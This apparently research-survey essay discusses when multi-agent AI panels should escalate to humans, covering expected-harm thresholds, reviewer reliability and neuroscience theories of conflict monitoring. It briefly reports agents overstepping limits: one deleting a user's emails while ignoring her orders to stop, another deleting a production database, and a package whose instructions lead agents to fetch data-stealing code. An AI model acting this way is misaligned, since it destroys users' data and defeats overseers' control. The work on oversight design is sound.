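Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed that irrelevant information can easily change both verdicts and explanations. They asked five small open models to compare summaries with the same content, each labelled with the kind of software that had supposedly written it. The labels changed much of the models' explanations even when the verdicts stayed the same. When the researchers replaced false labels with true ones, the models changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time. This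 fell to 5–22% when the models had to write down evidence with quotations first and then judge only from those notes. Sub-agents on a panel could follow the same procedure.

A justification that a sub-agent invents can still help predict which cases are disputed. It does more harm when a human relies on it to learn what the dispute is about, because two sub-agents might cite competing values when one of them had only reacted to an irrelevant word.

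The similarity score may also miss differences in position between texts on the same topic. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, used three programs that turn text into numbers to find arguments for or against a claim. The programs matched the topic but largely failed to distinguish arguments for the claim from arguments against it. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments that the best program returned were on the wrong side. The study didn't test the program Wawer and Chudziak used, but their 600-comment study contains a possible example of the same problem. One sub-agent read the comment about people "destroying everything we built" as dehumanising a group, and another read it as a political grievance and not an attack on anyone's identity. The average similarity for that panel was 0.78, so the method counted their reasoning as similar.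 Some "convergent" disagreements may therefore be differences of interpretation between texts that use the same words.

### Choosing who or what settles a split

If the sub-agents disagree about a fact, the system should first look for better evidence. For example, if sub-agents reviewing a database command disagree about whether it affects the live system, a program can check the configuration, and asking a person to guess would add little. If they agree that the command would permanently delete old customer records but disagree about whether privacy matters more than keeping a complete history, someone with authority over the company's data policy should decide, because a hired reviewer would only add another opinion.

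A similarity score is not enough to tell these cases apart. *TruthSplit* (2026) describes a system that prompts language models to classify a disagreement as one of values, definitions, assumptions or priorities. This label would give the human a specific question to answer, although the model can misclassify the disagreement. Even in contested areas, disagreements may be more about facts than values. In three debates about AI risk, *Why They Disagree* (2025) found that the speakers differed more over what will happen and how the world works than over which outcomes are desirable.

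In their companion paper, Wawer and Chudziak allow other considerations to override the four default responses. A system may decide a low-risk case automatically despite convergent disagreement if review is expensive. If the predicted risk is high or the law requires review, the case goes to a human even when all five sub-agents agree for similar reasons.

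## The view that expected harm should decide

A basic idea in decision theory is to compare the expected harm of acting with the burden of asking a human, and to choose whichever is smaller. On this view, a high-risk case should go to a human even when every sub-agent agrees, and disagreement matters only because it changes the estimated chance that an action is wrong.

Let q be the probability that an action is wrong, W the cost if it is, and A the cost of asking a human. A system that acts expects to lose q × W. A system that asks loses A, assuming for now that the human always decides correctly. It should therefore ask when

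q × W > A, or equivalently q > A/W.

If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, A/W is 1/4, so the system should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 25%. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. *Act or Escalate?* proves that A/W is the only optimal cut-off when the probabilities are calibrated, and that a constant bias does more harm the larger it is. With a 25% cut-off, a model that overstates its accuracy by 10 percentage points would keep acting until its real chance of error reached 35%.

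Suppose a review costs $20 of somebody's time, and a panel's approvals are wrong 1% of the time after a 5–0 vote and 40% of the time after a 3–2 vote.

| Proposed action | Vote | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete old customer records | 5–0 | $50,000 | $500 | Ask |
| Reword an internal help page | 3–2 | $10 | $4 | Act |
| Email a discount code to customers | 5–0 | $600 | $6 | Act |
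| Email a discount code to customers | 3–2 | $600 | $240 | Ask |

The unanimous deletion needs human review, but the disputed rewording doesn't. The panel's vote matters only for the email. With these error rates, the system should ask a human about any action that could cost more than $2,000 and about none that could cost less than $50, however the panel votes. Between those amounts, it should ask only when the panel disagrees.

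The range of error costs that justifies escalating only split votes can be narrow. In Kohli's panel of nine models, the majority verdict was wrong in about 9% of unanimous cases and 37% of split ones. A human should check all of that panel's verdicts if an error costs more than 11 times as much as a review, none of them if it costs less than 2.7 times as much, and only the split votes if the ratio is in between.

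The rule can also cover conflicts of values. *Act or Escalate?* defines a wrong decision as one that differs from what the human would have chosen, so a panel that can't tell which value its user would put first has a high chance of error even if it has all the facts. Estimating the harm from an error is harder, but a rough figure is enough for most actions. For example, the deletion in the table would still need a review even if the records were worth a tenth as much.

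### Robots that hand over control

Robotics researchers combined disagreement with risk some years before language model agents became common. Their robots learned by imitating an expert, and the problem was deciding when the expert should take over.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) trained several neural networks to imitate an expert and called the variance among their proposed actions "doubt". The learner kept control only if doubt was low and the networks' average proposal was close to the expert's own action. Checking the second condition requires knowing what the expert would do at every step, so the method makes training safer but doesn't save the expert any work.

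Disagreement among a robot's networks indicates that a situation is unfamiliar, but unfamiliar situations are not always the dangerous ones. When a robot threads a cable, its networks may agree about the last centimetre because they were trained on many examples of it, even though a slip of a few millimetres would ruin the attempt. They may disagree when the arm is in an unusual but harmless position in empty space.

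*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore added an estimate of risk. Another network, trained on earlier attempts, estimated how likely the robot was to finish the task from its current position. The robot called for help if the situation was novel or success looked unlikely. The supervisor chose how often the robot could call for help, and the algorithm set its cut-offs to match.

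In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance at the game by 58%. It added requests for help at familiar but risky moments, and it kept the number of requests within a limit. But a robot can fail at threading a cable hundreds of times while it learns to recognize failure, whereas a company can't let its database be deleted repeatedly to learn that risk.

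### Whether models follow the rule

A language model could apply the expected-harm rule itself, by judging how likely it is to be right and escalating when that likelihood is too low. *Act or Escalate?* tested eight models from four families on records of real decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

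Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included a statistic that showed how reliable the prediction was likely to be, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The researchers varied the statistic to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call the model's *implicit threshold*.

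The prompt did not yet include any costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But each threshold is optimal for a particular cost ratio, 1/(1 − threshold), shown in the last column.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in escalations, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
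| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The last two models would escalate more than half the time even if their predictions were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold, so a team that replaces one model with a larger one from the same company could get far more or far fewer escalations. On a separate set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, all six models tested escalated at least 68% of the time.

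The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the correct threshold. This barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which made the right choice in 63.9% of cases, up from 62.0%. When it could also reason at length before answering, it reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% with this information alone, and to 87.1% when it could also reason more.

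Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation worked even better. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on the film choices, which were left out of its training. But when the prompt omitted the accuracy statistic, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but at a cost ratio of four it made the right choice only 48–68% of the time.

The models' own estimates of their accuracy could not replace the statistic. They were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, estimating 80% when its accuracy was 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of comment. Larger models may estimate better, but ordinary code can apply the cut-off perfectly once q is found, which is the difficult part.

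### Estimating the chance of error from past cases

One source for q is a record of similar cases with known answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built such a record in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* for a panel of three models from different developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models debated multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds.

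After each round, the system averages the probabilities that the three models give to each option. It keeps two numbers, the probability of the leading option and its lead over the next one. Then it looks up the k past debates whose numbers at that round were most similar and counts how often the leading option was right. From that share it subtracts two safety margins:

bound = share right − bias margin − √( log(T·m/δ) / (2k) ).

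The bias margin allows for differences between the past debates and the current one. The last term allows for chance variation in a limited sample. T is the number of rounds, m is the number of values of k the system tries, and δ is the accepted chance that the bounds fail. Wang and colleagues tried neighbourhoods of 128, 256 and 512 debates, with δ at 3%. Suppose the leading option was right in 97% of the 512 nearest debates and the bias margin is 3 points. The last term is then 7.7 points, so the bound is about 86%.

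The user sets a budget β, the largest share of all questions on which the system may act and be wrong. Wang and colleagues reserve 3 percentage points of it for δ and 2 for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. The rest, α, is the chance of error the system may accept when it acts. With a budget of 33%, α is 28%, so the system acts as soon as the bound reaches 72%. If the bound is still below 72% after the last round, a human decides.

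The paper proves that wrong actions stay within the budget if new questions resemble the old ones, the bias margin is large enough, and the two numbers leave out no more than the reserved amount. The table shows results on four of its six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Budget for wrong actions | Questions acted on | Accuracy when acting | Wrong actions, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
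| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |

The system used only 9–12% of its budgets, but they were very loose. On LogiQA, for example, acting on every final answer would have been wrong about 24% of the time, still below the budget of 31%. Wang and colleagues had also chosen each budget so that the method would use no more than a tenth of it on the training data.

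A strict budget would be much harder to meet. Even if all 512 nearest debates had ended in the right answer and the bias margin were zero, the bound would be only 92.3%, so the system would never act with a budget below about 13%. Raising the bound to 99% would take about 30,000 nearest debates, all ending in the right answer. On the two other benchmarks, which were harder and had fewer than 800 questions each, the method could certify almost nothing unless the budget was above 75%.

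When the researchers tuned a simple cut-off on the leading option's probability to act on the same number of questions, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the bound's on all four benchmarks. The bound's advantage is that a developer can choose the tolerated error first and get a cut-off from it, instead of searching for one on each task.

The method still does better than waiting for disagreement. On LogiQA, all three models agreed at some point on 94% of the questions. Since about 24% of the final answers were wrong, most of the errors must have been on questions where the models had agreed. But a budget that counts wrong answers gives a misjudged logic puzzle the same weight as a deleted database, so a developer would need separate budgets for actions with different stakes.

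### What the human adds

The cost rule has so far assumed that the human is always right. A field called *learning to defer* drops this assumption. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained classifiers to hand over a case depending on how well the human was likely to do on it, as well as how well the classifier was. If h is the chance that the decision is still wrong after a human has reviewed it, asking is worthwhile when

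(q − h) × W > A.

With a cost ratio of four and a human who is wrong 10% of the time, the cut-off rises from 25% to 35%.

A person who approves by habit hardly lowers the chance of error. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so asking one of them removes only 13.6% of the expected loss. The cut-off is then A/W divided by 0.136. When W is four times A, the cut-off is 184%, so asking is never worth the time. When W is 1,000 times A, the cut-off rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

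Anthropic also ran its automatic reviewer on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six is a small number, and the company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that people help least with the dangerous commands that a model misses. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that the automatic check is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

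People who get too many permission prompts may also switch them off. According to Anthropic, by August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Reviewers seem to do better when they expect trouble. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of the threats, a much smaller share than Anthropic's testers missed. But they knew what the game was testing, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Some players also succeeded by refusing nearly everything. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the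 safe commands.

Neither study shows how many reviews a person can do well in a day, but the time each review takes limits the number. In the invented example at the start, the panel sent a human 1,509 of 10,000 actions, which would take about 126 hours to review at five minutes each. If there is time for only 50, the system should send the 50 where a review would prevent the largest expected loss. This amounts to raising A until the queue fits the time available, much as ThriftyDAgger adjusts its cut-offs to a supervisor's limit.

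Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems weakens the critical thinking that oversight requires, and that developers should design agents to support the reviewer's judgement and counteract the loss of skill. If they are right, a reviewer with a short queue, who sees only a few hard cases a month, may be fresh but out of practice. A developer could add test cases with known answers to the queue, which would provide practice and also measure h.

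### When the estimate comes from the same models

The most serious objection to deciding by expected harm is that the estimates of harm come from fallible models. Suppose three reviewers are checking a request to delete a production database, and all three mistake it for a practice copy. They will approve the deletion unanimously. The same mistake will lead them to underestimate the expected harm, because they will think a wrong deletion is unlikely and would take ten minutes to fix.

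This is less of a problem for estimating the harm an error would do than for estimating its probability. As with Crane's database, ordinary code can check many of the facts that determine the harm, including how many records a command would affect and how much money it would move. These facts can distinguish a $10 mistake from a $50,000 one without relying on a model's opinion, though they don't give an exact figure.

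When an error would do great harm, even a very small chance of one justifies a review. The deletion in the first table needs a review unless the chance of error is below 0.04%. To show with 95% confidence that unanimous approvals are that reliable, a developer would need about 7,500 comparable approvals without an error. Few teams will have that many for irreversible actions, so most should ask for human review every time.

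This is the argument for fixed rules, which send certain actions to a human whatever the panel's verdict. Anthropic uses something similar alongside its automatic reviewer. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets outside the user's environment, so a user who wants that must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Customers can add their own rules. The system also resumes asking for approval if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

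A rule stays fixed only if something outside the model enforces it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent had followed this procedure for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction when it condensed the material to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. Software that blocked every deletion until she clicked a button would not have depended on what the agent remembered.

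Fixed rules also have to be narrow. A rule that requires approval for every deletion would interrupt people all day over temporary files, and they would soon approve by habit. Limiting the rule to deletions that can't be restored from a backup would interrupt them much less, though somebody has to write code that recognises those deletions.

An agent can also cause the same damage in a way that no rule covers. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. If every reviewer trusts the instructions, neither a vote nor an estimate of harm is likely to flag that command. Willison suggests looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. In Crane's case, that would have meant keeping the production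 token out of any file the agent could read.

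## What brains monitor: conflict, surprise or the value of control

The choice between disagreement and expected harm as a trigger has a close parallel in neuroscience. A brain runs many processes at once, and some favour incompatible actions. Habit usually resolves this well enough, but sometimes a person has to concentrate and override it, which psychologists call *cognitive control*. Control takes effort, so people can't apply it to everything. Neuroscientists disagree about which signal triggers it. In one theory, the signal is conflict between possible responses, much like a split vote. In another, it is the expected benefit of control minus the effort it takes. A third emphasises surprise, the gap between what a person expected and what happened.

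All three theories concern the *anterior cingulate cortex* (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and especially its upper part, the dorsal ACC. Brain scans alone can't easily settle the dispute. The usual method, functional MRI (fMRI), tracks changes in blood oxygen and shows ACC activity during a huge range of tasks, so supporters of almost any theory can find scans that agree with it. Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander (2017), in *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, list studies that link the region to errors, pain, effort and other people's rewards.

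### Conflict between responses

Earlier theories of cognitive control explained how control changes behaviour but not what triggers it. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, objected that this left a little person inside the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that the brain detects the need for control by monitoring *conflict*, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. A developer who tells an AI system to call a human "when necessary" also fails to specify what should trigger the call.

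Their best-known example is the Stroop task. A person sees the name of a colour and has to say what colour the ink is. If the word "red" appears in green ink, the right answer is "green". But people read the word automatically, which also activates the answer "red", so they respond more slowly than when the word and the ink match.

In the theory, the ACC detects the conflict and signals the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. This region then strengthens attention to the ink, so the next mismatched word causes less conflict. When conflict stays low, attention to the ink weakens again. This loop could explain why the word interferes most in the first trial or two of a block, and why it interferes less when mismatched words are common.

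To simulate the loop, Botvinick and colleagues needed a number for conflict. They used *energy*, a quantity from the theory of neural networks:

conflict = −Σ w(i, j) · a(i) · a(j).

Here a(i) is the activity of response i, and w(i, j) is the strength of the connection between responses i and j. Incompatible responses suppress each other, so w is negative, and the minus sign in front makes the conflict positive. The sum runs over all pairs of responses.

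If w is −1 and "red" and "green" both have an activation of 0.5, the conflict is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If "red" has an activation of 0.95 and "green" only 0.05, the conflict is 0.0475, less than a fifth as much. The conflict would be just as low if the activations were swapped, making "green", the right answer, dominant. A confidently wrong response therefore produces almost no conflict, just as a unanimous error produces no disagreement on a panel.

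The same formula works for votes. If the two activations are the shares of a panel voting for and against an action, the conflict is 0.24 for a 3–2 vote, 0.16 for a 4–1 vote and 0 for a 5–0 vote, the same ranking that vote entropy gives. Unlike vote shares, activations don't have to add up to 1. Two strong responses, at 0.9 each, give a conflict of 0.81, while two weak ones, at 0.1 each, give 0.01. By this measure, a panel that splits 3–2 is in far more conflict if its reviewers are convinced than if they are hesitant, a difference that a vote count doesn't show.

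### Evidence that arrives after an error

People notice most of their errors in simple tasks, even when nobody points them out. In one experiment by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, young adults signalled 79% of their mistakes, taking about 0.7 seconds on average. A conflict monitor would seem unable to explain how people notice these errors if confident errors cause little conflict.

*The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) explains this by what happens after the response. People sometimes respond wrongly because they haven't finished processing what they see. Further evidence then activates the right response while the wrong one is still active. The table illustrates this with invented activations for the word "red" in green ink. Each cell is the product of the activations of "red" and "green".

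| Answer given | Before answering | While answering | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" (wrong) | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 |
| "Green" (right) | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 |

Conflict peaks just after the answer when a person makes an error, but before the answer when they get a difficult trial right. The peak after errors would explain the *error-related negativity*, a change in voltage at the scalp that peaks about a tenth of a second after a mistake and probably originates in the ACC.

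Critics had pointed out that correct answers on difficult trials don't produce the same change, although those trials involve plenty of conflict. Yeung and colleagues replied that researchers had looked for it too late in the trial. In their simulations, the conflict on correct trials occurred almost entirely before the response, and they confirmed their predictions about a voltage change in that earlier period in a new experiment.

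Another objection came from a task in which people respond to the middle letter of a row, such as the H in SSHSS. Mistakes produce a larger error signal when all the letters match, as in HHHHH, than when they conflict, which is the opposite of what a conflict theory seems to predict. In the simulations, late evidence produces this pattern because matching letters all support the right response and so activate it strongly after the mistake.

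Rabbitt and a colleague compared this kind of error correction to a committee that acts on the early votes and discovers its mistake as the rest come in. The correction depends on further evidence. People corrected more errors when the display stayed visible longer, and they detected 56% of their errors, instead of 79%, when the next display appeared 0.15 seconds after the mistake.

An AI panel could copy this by letting reviewers keep reading files after their first verdict and checking whether any change their verdict. An irreversible action would have to wait until they finish, since Crane's agent deleted a database in only nine seconds. More time helps only if the later evidence is better than the earlier evidence. Three reviewers that rely on the same misleading file may not discover their mistake by reading longer, just as a person who can't tell red ink from green won't discover one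 by looking longer.

### The value of control

Conflict shows that a task is going badly but not whether improving it is worth the trouble. Two of the conflict theory's originators helped to develop a broader theory to deal with this. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, propose that the ACC estimates what each possible use of control would be worth:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) · Value(outcome) − Cost(signal).

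The *state* is the current situation, including the person's motivation. A *signal* specifies what to control and how strongly, for instance "attend closely to the ink". A signal's expected value of control (EVC) is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under that signal, minus a penalty for the effort. An outcome's value includes any immediate reward and the value of the later situations it leads to. The ACC selects the signal with the highest EVC, and the lateral prefrontal cortex carries it out.

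Suppose someone doing the Stroop task can choose among three levels of effort. The table uses invented numbers to show the expected value of each level when a correct answer is worth 1, 10 or 100 points and an error is worth nothing.

| Effort | Chance of a right answer | Cost of effort | EVC at 1 point | EVC at 10 points | EVC at 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0 | **0.7** | 7 | 70 |
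| Moderate | 90% | 1 | −0.1 | **8** | 89 |
| High | 95% | 3 | −2.05 | 6.5 | **92** |

The best level of effort rises with the reward, even when the words and ink colours stay the same. A monitor that tracked only conflict would respond the same way whatever the reward.

In the theory, conflict is still one of several signs that the current level of control is too low, along with slow responses, errors, negative feedback and pain. The theory also covers which task to choose, while conflict indicates only that the present task needs more attention.

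Several findings fit this theory better than one based on conflict alone. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up some reward to avoid mentally demanding tasks. Vassena and colleagues describe studies in which the ACC became more active while people prepared for a difficult task, before any conflict or error could occur. They also report that ACC damage impairs animals' decisions about whether a reward is worth the effort, and that in humans such damage often accompanies apathy.

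The theory's breadth is also a weakness. In their 2017 review, Vassena and colleagues complained that nobody had yet turned it into a detailed model with predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. A theory that combines reward, effort, conflict and difficulty can fit many results if its supporters can choose the weights after seeing the data.

### Surprise at the outcome

William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed the *predicted response-outcome model* in 2011. In this model, the ACC learns which actions and outcomes are likely in a given situation and compares its predictions with what happens. It responds most strongly when an outcome it predicted fails to occur, whether that outcome would have been good or bad.

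One way to measure surprise is to score an outcome as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, then take the absolute difference between that score and the predicted probability. For someone who expects to be right 95% of the time, an error has a surprise of 0.95 and a correct answer a surprise of 0.05. If they expect to be right only 5% of the time, a correct answer has a surprise of 0.95.

This explains why errors cause more ACC activity when they are rare, a result that contradicted an earlier model in which activity depended on how likely an error was. It can also explain the effects of conflict. A mismatched word in the Stroop task makes two responses likely, so the ACC predicts both, and at least one prediction fails.

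Unlike conflict, surprise can alert a person who is confidently wrong, because they may notice that the result is not the one they expected. But this warning comes only after the action. Surprise also depends on experience. Alexander and Vassena illustrate this in *The surprising role of anterior cingulate in motivated control* with the example of locking the keys in the car, which is a great surprise the first time but not to someone who does it constantly, even though they are still locked out.

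### Choices under time pressure

Alexander and Vassena's article summarises a 2020 experiment they designed to test surprise against the value of control. Each of the 22 participants lay in a scanner and had 0.75 seconds to choose between two pairs of abstract pictures. They had already learned what each picture was worth, from €0.10 to €0.80, and received the value of one picture from the pair they chose.

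Alexander and Vassena read the EVC theory as predicting little ACC activity when one pair is much better, because the choice takes no effort, and when the pairs are worth nearly the same, because effort gains almost nothing. The surprise model predicts the opposite pattern, with high activity when the pairs lead to similar outcomes and also when one pair is far better, because such easy choices are rare and therefore unexpected.

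Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex matched the surprise model. The researchers found no brain region that matched their version of the expected value of control theory, and they called the result unambiguous.

In *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) argue that this was not a fair test. The version of the theory tested in 2020 assumed that people make hard choices on less evidence than easy ones, to be sure of answering before the deadline. The original analysis seemed to confirm this, using a model in which evidence for the two options builds up until it reaches a threshold. The estimated threshold was lower for hard choices.

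However, that model kept the threshold constant throughout each choice. Under a deadline, people often accept weaker evidence as time runs out, so Ritz and colleagues let the threshold fall during each choice. They also accounted for participants paying much more attention to the more valuable picture in each pair. This version fitted the behaviour far better, and in it harder choices had, if anything, higher thresholds.

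Ritz and colleagues then simulated choices with a model that never adjusts its threshold to the value or difficulty of the options. When they analysed these choices with the original method, they again found lower thresholds for hard choices, so the method can indicate a kind of control that isn't there.

The reanalysis removes the main support for the version of the value-of-control theory that Alexander and Vassena tested. But it concerns behaviour, so it doesn't show that the theory explains the scans, and ACC activity still matches the surprise model. Both teams have a stake in the answer, since Alexander helped to create the surprise model and Shenhav helped to create the value-of-control theory.

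Ritz and colleagues also raise a puzzle about adjusting effort to the exact values of the options. Anyone who already knows those values knows which option is better and needs no more effort to choose. An AI system deciding whether a review is worthwhile faces a similar problem if it must judge the action correctly before it can tell that its judgement needs checking.

### A model that learns how much control to use

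Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, argue that the rival theories describe parts of one process. Their model chooses both an action and a level of "boost", which stands for control. More boost improves performance but carries a penalty. After each result, the model uses surprise, the difference between the reward and what it expected, to update its estimates for both choices. It thereby learns how much control is worthwhile in each situation. Vriens and colleagues call this *meta-learning*, because the level of boost also affects how the model learns.

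They tested it on three experiments that had divided the field. The first was a simplified version of the speeded choice task that had supported the surprise theory. In the second, people held a list of words in mind and then said whether a new word was on it. Longer lists take more effort, and earlier studies had found ACC activity related to this effort even after ruling out surprise, which supported the value-of-control theory. The third was a foraging task, in which people either accepted one of the current offers or paid to look for better ones. Supporters of both theories had explained the foraging results in their own terms.

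The meta-learning model reproduced the pattern of brain activity in all three. Vriens and colleagues kept the settings from their earlier papers instead of adjusting them to the new data, which makes the fit more convincing. But in their model, ACC activity is a mixture of the value of a decision, surprise and the level of control, so the model can match more patterns than a theory with only one of these. A stronger test would be a new experiment where the model's prediction differs from those of all its rivals.

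### What individual neurons do

Unlike brain scans, electrodes can record single neurons. *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation* (Sheth, Mian and colleagues, 2012) reports recordings from 59 neurons in the dorsal ACC of six people during surgery for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients saw three digits and pressed a button to identify the one that differed. The researchers made this harder by putting that digit in a misleading position, using other digits that were also possible answers, or doing both.

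Among the 24 neurons that responded mainly to the digits, firing rose with the amount of interference. When the researchers compared trials with the same number of possible responses, firing was higher in those with more conflict. This favours the conflict explanation over those based on how many responses the ACC predicts.

The neurons' activity also rose faster if the previous trial had involved interference, and patients responded faster when the difficulty stayed the same from one trial to the next. Sheth and colleagues concluded that the dorsal ACC keeps a running prediction of how demanding the next trial will be. This conclusion combines elements of all three theories, though the correlation between activity on one trial and the next was only 0.15.

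Other recordings support parts of the conflict theory. *Conflict monitoring mechanism at the single-neuron level in the human ventral anterior cingulate cortex* (2018) reports neurons in the lower part of the ACC that tracked conflict while 12 patients did a Stroop task with emotional faces. The loop from the ACC to the lateral prefrontal cortex requires the signal to appear in the ACC first, and Tang observed that order in people with epilepsy (*Cascade of neural processing orchestrates cognitive control in human frontal cortex*).

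The ACC is not the only region with such a signal. In *Conflict detection and resolution in macaque frontal eye fields*, Yao and Vanduffel (2024) recorded neurons in an area that helps control eye movements. These neurons responded to conflict about a tenth of a second after the cue that caused it. Conflict may therefore arise and be detected in several places, without a central monitor.

It is also unclear whether conflict makes ACC activity stronger or only longer. Ruggeri, Meziane and colleagues (2019), in *A fine-grained time course investigation of brain dynamics during conflict monitoring*, measured electrical activity during the Stroop task. Mismatched words did not produce significantly stronger activity in the ACC than matching ones, but the activity they produced lasted longer. fMRI responds over several seconds, so longer activity can look like stronger activity. Some of the scans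 behind the conflict theory may therefore show only that people took more time.

Behavioural evidence poses another problem for the idea that conflict increases control. If it does, a mismatched word should help a person resist the next one. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, cites experiments in which people were more distracted after matching displays than after neutral ones, but equally distracted after mismatched and neutral displays. The brain's control loop therefore seems to work more by relaxing after easy trials than by tightening when it detects disagreement.

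### What happens when the ACC is damaged

Recordings and scans show that activity in the region correlates with conflict, but not that it affects behavior, so researchers also study people with damage there. In the study by Sheth and colleagues, a surgeon destroyed a small part of patients' dorsal ACC as treatment, and four of them repeated the task immediately afterwards. They made errors at the same rate as before, about 1.3%, and responded as fast, but their speed no longer depended on how hard the previous trial had been. The operation seemed to have removed this adjustment while leaving the ability to do the task.

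But the patients had also practised more by then. In *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions*, van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues (2015) tested people before and after a dummy treatment and concluded that practice could account for the change. In *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict Between Abstract Rules*, Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016) gave six patients a card-sorting task. Those with more damage to the ACC adapted to conflict normally, while damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex abolished the adaptation. This fits the theory's claim that the lateral prefrontal cortex carries out control, but not its claim that the ACC signals the need for it.

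*Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test. The study examined 176 patients with damage to various parts of the brain to map which areas the Stroop task depends on. Performance depended on the left lateral frontal region, with no sign that it depended on the ACC. Adding information about ACC damage to a statistical model of the scores made the model worse. In the same patients, the ability to list words beginning with a given letter did depend on areas that included the ACC, so the method could detect the effects of ACC damage.

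A supporter of the conflict theory could answer that the overall score is too crude a measure. If the ACC only adjusts attention from one trial to the next, a person without it might do about as well overall, as Sheth's patients did. Cipolotti and colleagues reply that damage should lower performance whether the ACC exerts control or adjusts it. Sheth's patients' results suggest otherwise, if the lost adjustment was real and not an effect of practice.

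Some animal evidence points the other way. *Reactive and Proactive Adaptation of Cognitive and Motor Neural Signals during Performance of a Stop-Change Task* reports that rats with damage to the ACC did worse than other rats when they had to cancel a movement they had already begun. But stopping a movement differs from naming a colour, and the human evidence that the ACC is necessary for dealing with conflict remains weak.

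Cipolotti and colleagues also make three objections that no experiment on the ACC would answer. Behaviour ranges continuously from simple to complex, so it may not need a separate controller. "Detecting" conflict has no clear meaning for brain tissue, because every neuron responds to its inputs in some way. Conflict also depends on the state of the whole system, including the controller, so nobody can define it as an independent input that directs the controller.

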